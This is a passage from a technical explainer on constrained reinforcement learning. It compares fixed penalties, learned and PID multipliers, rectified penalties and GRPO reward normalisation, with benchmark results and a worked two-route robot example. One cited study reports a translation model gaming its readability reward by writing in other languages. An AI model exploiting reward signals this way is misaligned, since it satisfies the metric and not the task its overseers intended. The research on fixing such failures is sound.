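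This shows how hard it is to find a good fixed λ. It doesn't establish that the best fixed λ is worse than a learned one, since the chosen values came from a smoothed curve and often missed their target. The learned multipliers weren't fully reliable either, as their average cost exceeded the limit in several cases. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of the PID controller, and they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

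### Constraints or fixed penalties?

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed weight on the cost is usually the wrong choice when a requirement is non-negotiable. They accept fixed weights for preferences with no clear threshold.

Their first objection is that no weight may exist that gives the right answer. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The best x makes sin x equal to the limit. But minimising cos x + c sin x gives x = π/2 whenever c is below 1 and x = 0 whenever c is above 1. The two-route robot has a similar problem, since its best p jumps from 1 to 0 as the penalty passes 6. At a penalty of exactly 6, the right policy ties for best, but in the cosine example no value of c makes the right answer minimise the weighted sum.

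Learning the multiplier does not solve this by itself. In the cosine example, ordinary gradient updates to x and the multiplier either oscillated or got stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer by damping the updates to the multiplier, which has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared violation.

Their second objection is that finding a suitable weight takes work. They trained a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights from 0 to 100 came within a percentage point of the target. The closest gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. A learned multiplier reached the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84%, and settled at about 1.83. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight near that value.

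Another test took seven training runs to find a weight that left half of a neural network's connections active. A poorly chosen weight left only 25% active, but that network still had a training accuracy of 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the one that met the target. Both tests were small classification problems, so they don't show how much tuning a reinforcement learning task would need.

The third objection is about accountability. Lowering the robot's penalty from 7 to 5 takes it from never using the fast route to always using it, yet the change looks like routine tuning. Under a constraint, somebody would have to raise the budget from 0.1 to 1 to permit the same behaviour, and a reviewer could see and question that change.

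These objections don't apply to every fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to violations, and Certifiable Safe RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, uses one. It keeps λ fixed and maximises

J_R(π) − λ max(J_C(π) − d, 0)

For the two-route robot, this is 4 + 6p − λ max(p − 0.1, 0). It rises with p until the robot reaches its budget at p = 0.1, then falls if λ is above 6. So a λ of 7, 20 or 1,000 gives p = 0.1 and a reward of 4.6, whereas an ordinary fixed penalty of any of these sizes gives p = 0.

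Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty, because a finite λ gives the penalised problem the same solutions as the constrained one. Any λ above λ* is large enough. With a zero duality gap, every policy satisfies J_R(π) ≤ J* + λ*(J_C(π) − d), so the penalised score of an over-budget policy is at most J* − (λ − λ*)(J_C(π) − d). This is less than J*, the score of the best policy within budget, which incurs no penalty.

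Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require knowing λ*. If the absolute value of the reward never exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the budget by at most ε. For the robot, R_max is 10, so guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 this way takes a λ of 1,000, although any λ above 6 prevents the excess completely. The proof assumes that the best reward within budget isn't negative. Without that assumption, the same argument needs a λ twice as large. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment without using R_max, so the theorem gives little assurance about their trained models.

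A large rectified penalty can still make a policy more cautious than the budget requires, because training estimates J_C from a batch of trips. Suppose the penalty switches on whenever a batch of 100 trips measures over budget. Near the budget, the update pushes p up with a force of 6 when the penalty is off and down with a force of λ − 6 when it is on. If training otherwise estimates these forces accurately, they balance when 6/λ of the batches measure over budget. At λ = 12, this is half of the batches, so p stays near 0.1. At λ = 1,000, it is only 0.6% of the batches, so the robot ends up taking the fast route on fewer than one trip in twenty.

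Pandit and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in language models. With λ fixed at 30, every answer they plotted was safe according to their cost model, but many were less helpful. With a λ that varied between 3 and 10 during training, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, remained unsafe. The researchers attribute these unsafe answers to the instability of a changing multiplier, but the fixed penalty was at least three times as large. If deterring the unsafe answers required a λ between 10 and 30, a learned multiplier might have worked just as well if it had been allowed to rise that far.

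A separate test gives better evidence for the rectified penalty. Pandit and colleagues trained models with either a rectified penalty or a learned multiplier, using either their own cost model or the one from Safe RLHF, and human reviewers judged the answers. With the Safe RLHF cost model, the rectified penalty raised the share of safe answers from 64.0% to 70.3%. With their own cost model, it raised the share from 75.3% to 93.6%. The penalty's effect therefore depended heavily on the quality of the cost scores.

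The table shows each approach applied to the two-route robot with a budget of 0.1. For the learned multipliers, p is the long-run average after λ has had time to adjust.

| Approach | Fast route earns 10 | Fast route earns 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 20 on all cost | p = 0; reward 4 | p = 1; ten times the budget |
| Fixed penalty of 20 on the excess only | p = 0.1; reward 4.6 | p = 1; ten times the budget |
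| Learned multiplier capped at 50 | p ≈ 0.1; reward about 4.6 | p = 1; ten times the budget |
| Learned multiplier without a cap | p ≈ 0.1; reward about 4.6 | p ≈ 0.1; reward about 13.6 |

The rectified penalty addresses the first objection of Ramirez and colleagues, and addresses the third by keeping the budget visible. It also needs less tuning than an ordinary fixed penalty, because any value above λ* works in theory. But λ* depends on the task reward, so a fixed value can become too low when the reward rises. A learned multiplier can adjust if its cap is high enough. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the constraint. A cap of 50 removes this sign, because λ would stay at 50 whether the budget was impossible to meet or the robot needed a multiplier of 96 to meet it.

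## Does a learned multiplier keep up with the reward during training?

A learned multiplier without a cap can eventually reach any value, but it rises at a limited speed. In the earlier training example, with a step size of 0.5, λ rose by 0.45 a round and passed 6 after 14 rounds. If the fast route earns 100 instead of 10, λ has to pass 96, which takes 214 rounds. Until then, the robot takes the fast route on every trip.

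The delay returns whenever the reward rises. If λ has settled near 6 when the new contract begins, the robot is over budget for about 200 rounds. If the robot is also learning to drive faster, so that the fast route earns 1 more each round, the λ needed to deter it from taking that route rises by 1 per round. The actual λ rises by only 0.45 per round, so it falls further behind, and the penalty has no effect as long as the reward keeps growing at that rate.

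A larger step size makes λ rise faster. With η = 8, λ passes 96 in 14 rounds. But to choose η in advance, a designer needs to know how large the reward will become, just as they would to set a fixed penalty.

### An average that no single policy achieves

Once λ is oscillating around 6 in the original example, the robot goes fast in one round out of ten, so its average cost and reward equal those of the constrained problem's solution. But no single policy during training takes the fast route one time in ten. Each policy either always takes it, which incurs ten times the budgeted cost, or never takes it, which gives up the extra reward that the budget allows.

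The update rule also shows how quickly the average comes right. As long as λ never falls to zero, the excesses over K rounds add up to the total change in λ divided by η. If λ starts at 0, the average excess is

λ_K/(ηK)

With λ near 6 and η = 0.5, the average excess is 12/K, or 0.012 after 1,000 rounds. With λ near 96, it is 192/K. The average cost is still almost three times the budget after 1,000 rounds, and the average excess takes about 19,000 rounds to fall to 0.01.

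Optimisation theorists call each successive policy an iterate. Average-iterate convergence means the average over all rounds approaches the solution, and last-iterate convergence means the current policy does. Last-iterate convergence matters more in practice because engineers normally deploy the last policy.

The distinction also matters for safety during training. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied agents that learn an unknown CMDP over K episodes, and measured constraint violations in two ways, which match the soft and hard totals described earlier:

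weak regret: Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

strong regret: Σ max(J_C(π_k) − d, 0)

Each sum runs over the policies π_1 to π_K. They defined weak and strong regret for lost reward in the same way. In the weak version, an overcautious episode cancels an unsafe one. Suppose the robot alternates between taking the fast route 20% of the time and never taking it. Its average cost is 0.1 and its average reward is 4.6, so after any even number of episodes its weak regret is zero for both cost and reward. But its cost is twice the budget in every second episode, so its strong regret for cost keeps growing by an average of 0.05 per episode.

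Efroni and his co-authors proved that strong regret grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors, for algorithms that solve a linear programme before every episode. They could prove this bound only for the weak regret of Lagrangian algorithms, and left open whether a stronger result was possible.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the cancellation really happens because the method oscillates, and that the weak guarantee isn't just the result of a weak proof. They ran the standard primal-dual algorithm on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which high-reward actions tended to do badly on the constraint. The policies kept swinging between safe and unsafe throughout training. Measured by weak regret, the standard algorithm even looked better than their proposed replacement.

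### What a last-iterate guarantee adds and assumes

Their replacement makes two changes, both controlled by a small number τ. The policy earns a bonus of τ times its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and λ shrinks slightly in every round:

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)

The algorithm keeps the result between 0 and a maximum. With the entropy bonus, the two-route robot no longer jumps from one route to the other at λ = 6. Its best probability of going fast becomes

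p = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 6)/τ))

which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as λ passes 6. There is now a value of λ at which the robot's best policy is a particular mixture, and training can settle there.

The final policy has a small bias because λ stops changing when J_C − d = τλ, which leaves the policy over budget by τλ. With τ = 0.001 and λ near 6, the robot takes the fast route 10.6% of the time. If the fast route earns 100, λ settles near 96 and the robot takes that route almost 20% of the time, about twice the budget. A stronger reward therefore requires a smaller τ, but a smaller τ makes the curve steeper, which requires smaller steps. With τ = 0.001, if the robot finds its best policy in each round, λ settles only when the step size η is below about 0.02. At that step size, λ takes more than 300 rounds to reach 6.

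The proofs reflect this trade-off. Müller and colleagues show that when the algorithm can compute expected rewards and costs exactly, the last policy comes within ε of the best reward and of satisfying every constraint after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε¹⁰. Halving the error can therefore take about 1,000 times as many rounds. When the agent has to learn the CMDP from experience, strong regret grows no faster than K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. The average violation per episode tends to zero, but halving the bound on it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound. Müller and colleagues describe their theoretical settings as too pessimistic, and they chose the settings for their simulations by experiment.

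This was the first proof that a primal-dual algorithm for unknown CMDPs can't keep breaking its constraints at the same rate forever. It shows that the share of episodes with more than a given violation shrinks towards zero, but it doesn't guarantee that every episode is safe. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and Slater's condition, and it does not cover neural networks.

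### The multiplier as a feedback controller

Most attempts to reduce the swings with neural networks change how λ responds to the measured cost. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treat training as a system that drifts towards higher cost as the agent learns to earn reward, and λ as the control that counters this drift. The usual update is then integral control, because λ is a running sum of past errors.

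A version of the two-route example shows why a running sum produces oscillation. Suppose the robot changes its policy gradually, as a neural network would, at a speed proportional to the advantage of going fast:

dp/dt = κ(6 − λ)

dλ/dt = η(p − 0.1)

Time t counts rounds, and κ is how quickly the policy learns. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −κη(p − 0.1)

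This equation also describes a weight on a frictionless spring. If training starts at p = 0.1 and λ = 0, then p swings by 6√(κ/η) to either side of 0.1. With κ = 0.0001 and η = 0.5, the swing is 0.085 and each full cycle takes about 890 rounds. If the fast route earns 100, the 6 becomes 96 and the swing would be sixteen times as large, but p cannot exceed 1. The robot reaches that limit after about 100 rounds, when λ is only 24.

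Stooke and his co-authors saw in training curves that λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. This lag also follows from the equations, because λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit.

Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard tool for thermostats and industrial machines, whose letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

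λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(J_C − J_C,prev, 0))

The term I is the running sum of J_C − d, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero, and J_C,prev is the cost in the previous round. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls, even before the sum changes. In the spring equation it acts as friction. With K_P = 142, p rises to 0.13 instead of 0.185, then returns to 0.1 without dropping below it. Friction reduces the effect of a strong reward but doesn't remove it. With a fast route worth 100, p still climbs to about 0.6 before falling.

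The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the limit, so it can slow the agent down before a violation. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it doesn't impede the decrease. The integral term is still necessary because the other two terms are zero when the cost is steady at the limit, and only the integral term can then supply the λ* that keeps the cost there.

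Stooke and colleagues tested these controllers with PPO in Safety Gym, on robots ranging from a simple moving point to a four-legged one with twelve joints. In most of the environments, the ordinary multiplier made the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly. They measured total violation by adding up only the cost above the limit during training, so periods below the limit could not offset periods above it. In four tasks, adding a proportional term lowered this total for every K_I below 0.1. In the task where they compared total violation with reward, the proportional term gave combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary multiplier did not reach at any setting. In another task, a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

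Raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. In Müller and colleagues' small CMDP, by contrast, a larger learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. The two results are compatible because one learning rate sets the speed of both the policy and λ in Müller and colleagues' algorithm, whereas K_I affects only λ. In the spring equation, the size of the swing depends on κ/η, so it shrinks when η rises alone and stays the same when κ and η rise together.

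This puts practice at odds with earlier convergence proofs, which required λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and his co-authors point out that this requirement implies the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. When they multiplied the rewards in one task by ten, training behaved as if the controller's settings were ten times too small.

Later evidence for PID control is mixed. After considerable tuning, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with an ordinary multiplier, compared with 19.9 for an agent that ignored cost. But the costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 with an ordinary multiplier. Spoor and colleagues also found no clear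 winner. PID's three settings can suit one task well and another badly, and Stooke and his co-authors chose theirs by hand.

### Benchmark results from 2019 to 2026

Lagrangian methods became a standard baseline partly because of the 2019 Safety Gym comparison by Ray and colleagues, which also tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO chooses each policy change so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. In theory, it is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraint at every update, whereas the Lagrangian methods allowed violations until λ had risen. Stooke and his co-authors report that the simpler Lagrangian methods still did as well as CPO or better.

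A newer comparison had a similar result. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran twelve algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds each. CPO ended above the limit in three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost of 33 in the worst. PPO-Lagrangian ended above the limit in two, by less than 2 each time.

Their own method, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a second penalty that applies only while the agent is over budget. The total weight on the cost is

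λ + f × max(J_C − d, 0)/‖∇J_C‖²

The gradient ∇J_C describes how the cost responds to small changes in the network's weights, and ‖∇J_C‖ is its length. A large correction would overshoot if the cost responds strongly, but is needed if the cost hardly responds. The formula therefore scales the extra penalty so that one full step along it would remove a fraction f of the excess, if the cost changes roughly linearly. The extra penalty is zero when the cost is within the budget, so it does not change which policies solve the constrained problem.

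The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with a PID multiplier. Each cell in the middle columns gives the reward and then the cost near the end of training. The last column lists the methods in the same order and gives the average number of epochs each took to return within the cost limit after exceeding it. An epoch is 20,000 steps.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | Epochs to recover |
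|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232; 24.5 | 3,134; 24.3 | 3,190; 25.3 | 5.2; 14.0; 8.9 |
| Humanoid | 6,497; 18.0 | 6,415; 25.5 | 6,417; 26.4 | 4.9; 9.7; 6.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008; 15.5 | 1,841; 24.6 | 2,798; 24.2 | 8.2; 26.3; 9.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692; 7.1 | 607; 22.6 | 1,579; 21.4 | 2.3; 20.7; 9.5 |
| Swimmer | 91; 4.8 | 64; 30.5 | 67; 24.7 | 4.4; 8.7; 12.8 |
| Car, buttons | 0.7; 23.4 | 0.5; 25.8 | −1.4; 32.7 | 4.5; 11.8; 12.3 |
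| Car, goal | 27.1; 24.0 | 27.7; 26.8 | 6.2; 24.6 | 4.2; 7.2; 6.1 |
| Point, buttons | 10.2; 24.4 | 9.1; 24.1 | 1.4; 24.0 | 3.7; 5.1; 5.0 |
| Point, goal | 23.8; 23.7 | 21.8; 22.0 | 6.4; 25.1 | 3.1; 7.1; 6.5 |

In all nine tasks, CSPO met the limit and recovered fastest of the three methods. The PID multiplier earned little reward in the navigation tasks, perhaps because it used the same settings for all nine tasks.

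Faster recovery does not always mean fewer violations. On Ant, Belouadah and colleagues counted about 122 violations for both CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian. It is also unclear how much scaling by the gradient contributes. APPO, an older method with a squared penalty and no such scaling, recovered faster than CSPO in three of the five running tasks, though more slowly in all four navigation tasks. CSPO was also partly tuned to the benchmark, with f set to 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks. It was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the starting value and step size of λ.

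Structural dual adaptation goes further and gives up the running sum. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the opponent who sets λ after seeing the policy, and whose best choice switches from 0 to the highest allowed value as the cost passes the budget. Their method replaces this switch with a smooth response, which it calculates afresh from each batch of episodes. Between zero and the maximum, the result satisfies

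λ = β(c + m − d)

Here c is the mean cost of the batch, and β sets the strength of the response. The term m is also an average cost, but it gives more weight to episodes that score well after the penalty. It is high when the best-scoring episodes are also the costly ones, so λ rises in the batches where reward and safety conflict. Because c and m both count toward the budget d, the penalty can start while the mean cost is still within budget.

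On five running tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, structural dual adaptation had the highest reward among the PPO-based methods that met the limit in four tasks, and came within 6 points of PPO-Lagrangian's 3,206 in the fifth, Ant. The two methods differed more in how often they exceeded the limit during training. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a mean cost of 22.5, within the limit, but 38.7% of its updates had been over it. Structural dual adaptation reduced this share to 6.7%, and on another running robot, Walker2d, from 41.7% to 13.0%. Its λ changed about ten times as much between updates as PPO-Lagrangian's, so the steadier cost did not come from a steadier λ.

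Part of the improvement may come from aiming below the cost limit, since a penalty that starts early works like a safety margin. Yu and colleagues tested this with a variant that used a fixed margin instead of an adaptive one. On Ant, the variant exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, so adapting the margin seems to matter. On Swimmer, the full method still exceeded the limit in 27% of updates.

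They also tested it on HASARD, a benchmark where the agent sees through a first-person camera. It was the only method to stay within budget in all 18 settings, and in each setting it had the highest reward of the methods that met the budget. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in 15 settings, though by less than 15% in all but one of them. The results for the other methods came from archived runs, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

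Without a running sum, however, λ cannot keep rising until it is high enough. The two-route robot's c and m are at most 1, so with the paper's β of 0.1, λ never exceeds 0.19 and the robot always goes fast. For λ to reach 6, β would have to be above 3. For λ to reach 96, β would have to be above 50, and the maximum λ would have to be higher than the 10 used in the experiments. This problem doesn't arise in running tasks because their costs are in the tens or hundreds. Yu and colleagues' bound on the final violation grows with the reward an unsafe policy could gain over a safe one, and their convergence proof requires a small β.

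### When violations are rare

All of these methods respond to measured cost, so when accidents are rare, λ falls after most batches and jumps after a few, as in the railway crossing example. Suppose the fast route now causes a collision once in 1,000 trips, the slow route never does, and the budget is one collision in 2,000 trips. A robot that always takes the fast route collides at twice the budgeted rate, but about 94% of 64-trip batches contain no collision.

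λ still rises on average, because the rare jumps outweigh the many small falls, but it rises very slowly. The fast route earns 6 more at an expected cost of 0.001, so λ has to reach 6,000. With η = 0.5 it rises by about 0.00025 a round and needs roughly 24 million rounds. With η = 100,000 it needs only about 120 rounds, during which the robot has about eight collisions. But with steps this large, each collision raises λ by about 1,500 and each clean batch lowers it by 50. While the robot always goes fast, ten clean batches in a row happen more than half the time, and they lower λ by 500 even though the route is as dangerous as before.

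The refinements don't solve this. A proportional or derivative term reacts strongly to a batch with a collision but has nothing to react to in the next one. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the cost gradient may become noisy when costs are sparse. Structural dual adaptation calculates λ from the current batch, so the penalty disappears in any batch without a collision, because c and m are both zero.

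Larger batches help, but it takes about 3,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Averaging the cost over many past batches gives a steadier estimate but brings back the delay. A designer can also count near misses, which are more common. The budget then limits near misses, and how many collisions it allows depends on how reliably near misses predict collisions.

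## How can reward normalisation weaken a constraint whose multiplier is high?

The multiplier λ affects the policy only through the numbers that the training code feeds into the policy update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, rescales these numbers separately for every prompt. This rescaling can leave a high λ with little effect or give a low λ far too much effect.

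### How GRPO scores answers

For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a reward function gives each answer i a score R_i. The advantage of an answer is

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. PPO usually compares an answer's reward with the expected reward predicted by a second network, the critic. GRPO compares it with the rewards of the other answers in its group, so it needs no critic. For a robot, the group is a set of trips from the same starting point.

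Dividing by the standard deviation removes both the units of the reward and the size of the penalty. Suppose the two-route robot makes two fast trips and six slow ones, and the code subtracts λ from the reward of each fast trip. At λ = 7, a fast trip scores 3 and a slow one 4, which gives advantages of −1.73 and 0.58. At λ = 96, a fast trip scores −86, but the advantages are still −1.73 and 0.58. At λ = 5, the fast trips get +1.73, the same as with no penalty.

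So λ determines only which route scores higher. Without the division, a higher λ would also push the robot away from the fast route more strongly.

### Weights that add up to 1

Dividing by 1 + λ, the safeguard against huge steps mentioned earlier, replaces the multiplier with two weights. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) used this form in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. Their robots had to minimise a cost, such as control effort, while keeping the task reward above a minimum, so λ multiplied the reward. They gave the reward a weight of λ/(λ + 1) and the cost a weight of 1/(λ + 1).

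Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to several constraints. Training adjusts a number z_k for each constraint, and the weights are

λ_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_R) + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The task reward gets the remaining weight, λ_R = 1 − λ_1 − … − λ_K. With one constraint, a constraint weight of λ has the same effect as an ordinary multiplier of λ/(1 − λ). The two-route robot gives up the fast route only if the constraint weight is above 0.86, or above 0.99 if that route earns 100.

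Roy and colleagues tested this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, and then replacing it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, λ kept growing, the critic's errors grew very large and the agent's performance fell sharply, whereas training stayed stable with bounded weights.

The drawback is that constraints can use up nearly all of the weight. An agent with five constraints learned to satisfy them but never learned its navigation task. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent should reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and using that constraint's weight for the task reward whenever it was larger than λ_R.

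### Mixing first or standardising first

A designer who combines GRPO with a multiplier can either mix reward and cost into one score and then standardise it, or standardise reward and cost separately and then mix them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and recommends the second.

If the code mixes first, the score of answer i is

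S_i = λ_R R_i − λ_1 C_{1,i} − … − λ_K C_{K,i}

Let σ_R, σ_k and σ_S be the standard deviations of the reward, cost k and the mixed score within the group. An answer's reward differs from the group mean by σ_R Z_R, where Z_R is the standardised reward, and its cost k differs by σ_k Z_k. Substituting these into S_i and dividing by σ_S gives

A_i = (λ_R σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λ_1 σ_1/σ_S) Z_1 − … − (λ_K σ_K/σ_S) Z_K

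The effective weight on constraint k is therefore λ_k σ_k/σ_S instead of λ_k. A constraint whose cost varies little within the group gets little weight.

Suppose the rewards in a group have a spread of 5 and the costs a spread of 0.3, as a yes-or-no cost does when one answer in ten violates the constraint. With a weight of 0.1 on the reward and 0.9 on the cost, the reward term has size 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the constraint term 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The reward has nearly twice as much influence, although the logged constraint weight is 0.9. The table assumes that reward and cost are uncorrelated.

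| Weight on reward | Weight on constraint | Effective weight on reward, mixing first | Effective weight on constraint, mixing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

The two terms are equal when the constraint's weight is about 0.94. If only one answer in a hundred violated the constraint, the cost spread would be 0.1 and the weight would have to be 0.98 for the terms to be equal. When the code standardises first, the weights in the first two columns apply unchanged.

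Neither order helps when every answer in a group violates a yes-or-no constraint. Every answer then has the same cost, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and the constraint gives no signal at any λ. If a model violates the constraint 95% of the time on some prompt, 44% of its groups of 16 contain only violations. λ keeps rising because its update uses the raw cost, but a higher λ has no effect in those groups. A graded cost, such as how long a violation lasts, would usually still vary between the answers.

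### Is the problem one of scale?

The imbalance of 0.5 to 0.27 exists before the code divides by σ_S. It comes from the units of reward and cost, so a designer could correct it by rescaling either one. Two studies of GRPO with several rewards suggest that scale explains much of the problem.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising the rewards before summing them makes every correlation 1/√K for K rewards, or 0.71 for two.

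Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model learned to write in other languages, which scored well on readability, and the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 15% to 69%. When each reward was standardised separately, the share fell to 6%. But it reached 71% with a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the division can't be the main cause here. On English-to-Japanese translation, they also tried fixed divisors, estimated for each reward before training. This worked almost as well as standardising within each group, and they conclude that what matters is a reasonable scale.

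A large explicit penalty also worked. When the readability reward heavily penalised any output that wasn't in Chinese, only 1.2% of ordinary GRPO's outputs were in other languages.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardise each reward first in *GDPO*, then rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch. They object that GRPO loses information. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

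In Liu and colleagues' tool-use test, the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for correct format was 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B used the right format in 76% of cases after training with GRPO and 81% with GDPO. When they removed the division from GRPO, the average over five runs was 0%. The division can therefore protect a reward with a small range, which is another reason not to attribute every imbalance to it. *APE* (2026), on image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) have since adopted GDPO.

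Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't make the weights reliable. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, and halving the weight on length barely changed how often it exceeded the limit. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the model maximised it at either weight. Giving that reward only for correct answers had a clearer effect. On AIME competition problems, accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

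### What a shared divisor adds

Girgis and colleagues blame the divisor σ_S, because it depends on the multipliers. For one group of answers, they write the policy update as

g = D/σ_S, where D = λ_R N_R − λ_1 N_1 − … − λ_K N_K

N_R is the change in the network's weights that would raise the reward fastest, as estimated from the group, and N_k is the change that would raise cost k fastest. Their main theorem gives the effect of raising z_k, the number behind the weight on constraint k:

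∂g/∂z_k = λ_k ( ∂g/∂λ_k − Σ_j λ_j ∂g/∂λ_j )

∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + D Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S³

The sum over j includes the reward. The term −N_k/σ_S produces the intended effect, a stronger push against cost k. The covariance term appears because changing λ_k also changes σ_S. Girgis and colleagues conclude that raising one multiplier changes the relative contributions of the reward and the other constraints.

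This can't be right for a single group, because dividing D, the ordinary Lagrangian update, by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. The covariance term is a multiple of D, so it only lengthens or shortens the update. The sum over j is zero, because doubling all the weights doubles both D and σ_S. If the divisor distorts training, it must be because it differs between prompts and makes every group's update about the same size.

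For example, a robot might work in ten buildings that it can't tell apart. The fast route earns 1 more than the slow route in every building, but in one building it always causes a collision, which has a cost of 1. At λ = 20, going fast changes the average score by 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1, so the robot should go slow.

GRPO collects a group of trips in each building. In nine buildings, the fast trips score 1 more than the slow ones, and in the tenth they score 19 less. If the share of fast trips is the same everywhere, dividing by σ_S makes the difference the same size in all ten buildings. Nine groups then push the robot towards the fast route and one pushes it away. Raising λ to 1,000 doesn't change this, so no multiplier can stop the robot from going fast.

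If the code standardises first, the reward pushes the robot towards the fast route in all ten groups, and the penalty pushes against it in the tenth with a strength of λ. The robot switches to the slow route once λ is above 10. The problem would also disappear if the robot could recognise the tenth building and learn a separate rule for it. A neural network falls between having one shared rule and having separate rules, because it can respond to differences between prompts but uses the same weights for all of them.

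Dividing by σ_S can also restore the reward's full weight. When all the answers in a group have the same cost, σ_S equals λ_R σ_R, so the advantage is Z_R even if λ_R is only 0.01. Similarly, when all the answers have the same reward but different costs, a constraint weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

### Too much enforcement in a gridworld

Girgis and colleagues saw the effect of a low weight in a simple simulation. An agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid with lava on a fifth of its squares. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and had a battery that it could recharge by standing still. One constraint limited contact with lava to a rate of 1%, and another set the same limit for having a low battery.

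When the code mixed before standardising, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. The agent became too cautious and reached its goal less often. When the code standardised before mixing, the agent used the leeway the limits allowed, and its performance varied less across five seeds.

Under mixing first with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 removed almost all contact with lava. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to how cost and reward varied within groups. A likely reason is that early in training, in many groups no attempt reached the goal. All the rewards in such a group are zero, so the lava cost alone determines the update.

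### Too little enforcement in driving

Their driving experiment had the opposite result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-VL to plan four seconds of driving from camera images. They trained it first on human driving, then on about 11,000 further scenes using GRPO with groups of 16 plans. Three constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The task reward combined progress along the route with comfort, lane keeping and a safe time gap.

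Stage 1 of the test used 450 real scenes. Stage 2 used 5,462 synthetic scenes, many of which started with the car in a bad position. The overall score in the table multiplies the task score by zero if the plan breaks a hard rule. The tuned weights were 0.8 for the drivable area, 0.1 for collisions, and 0.05 each for direction and the task reward.

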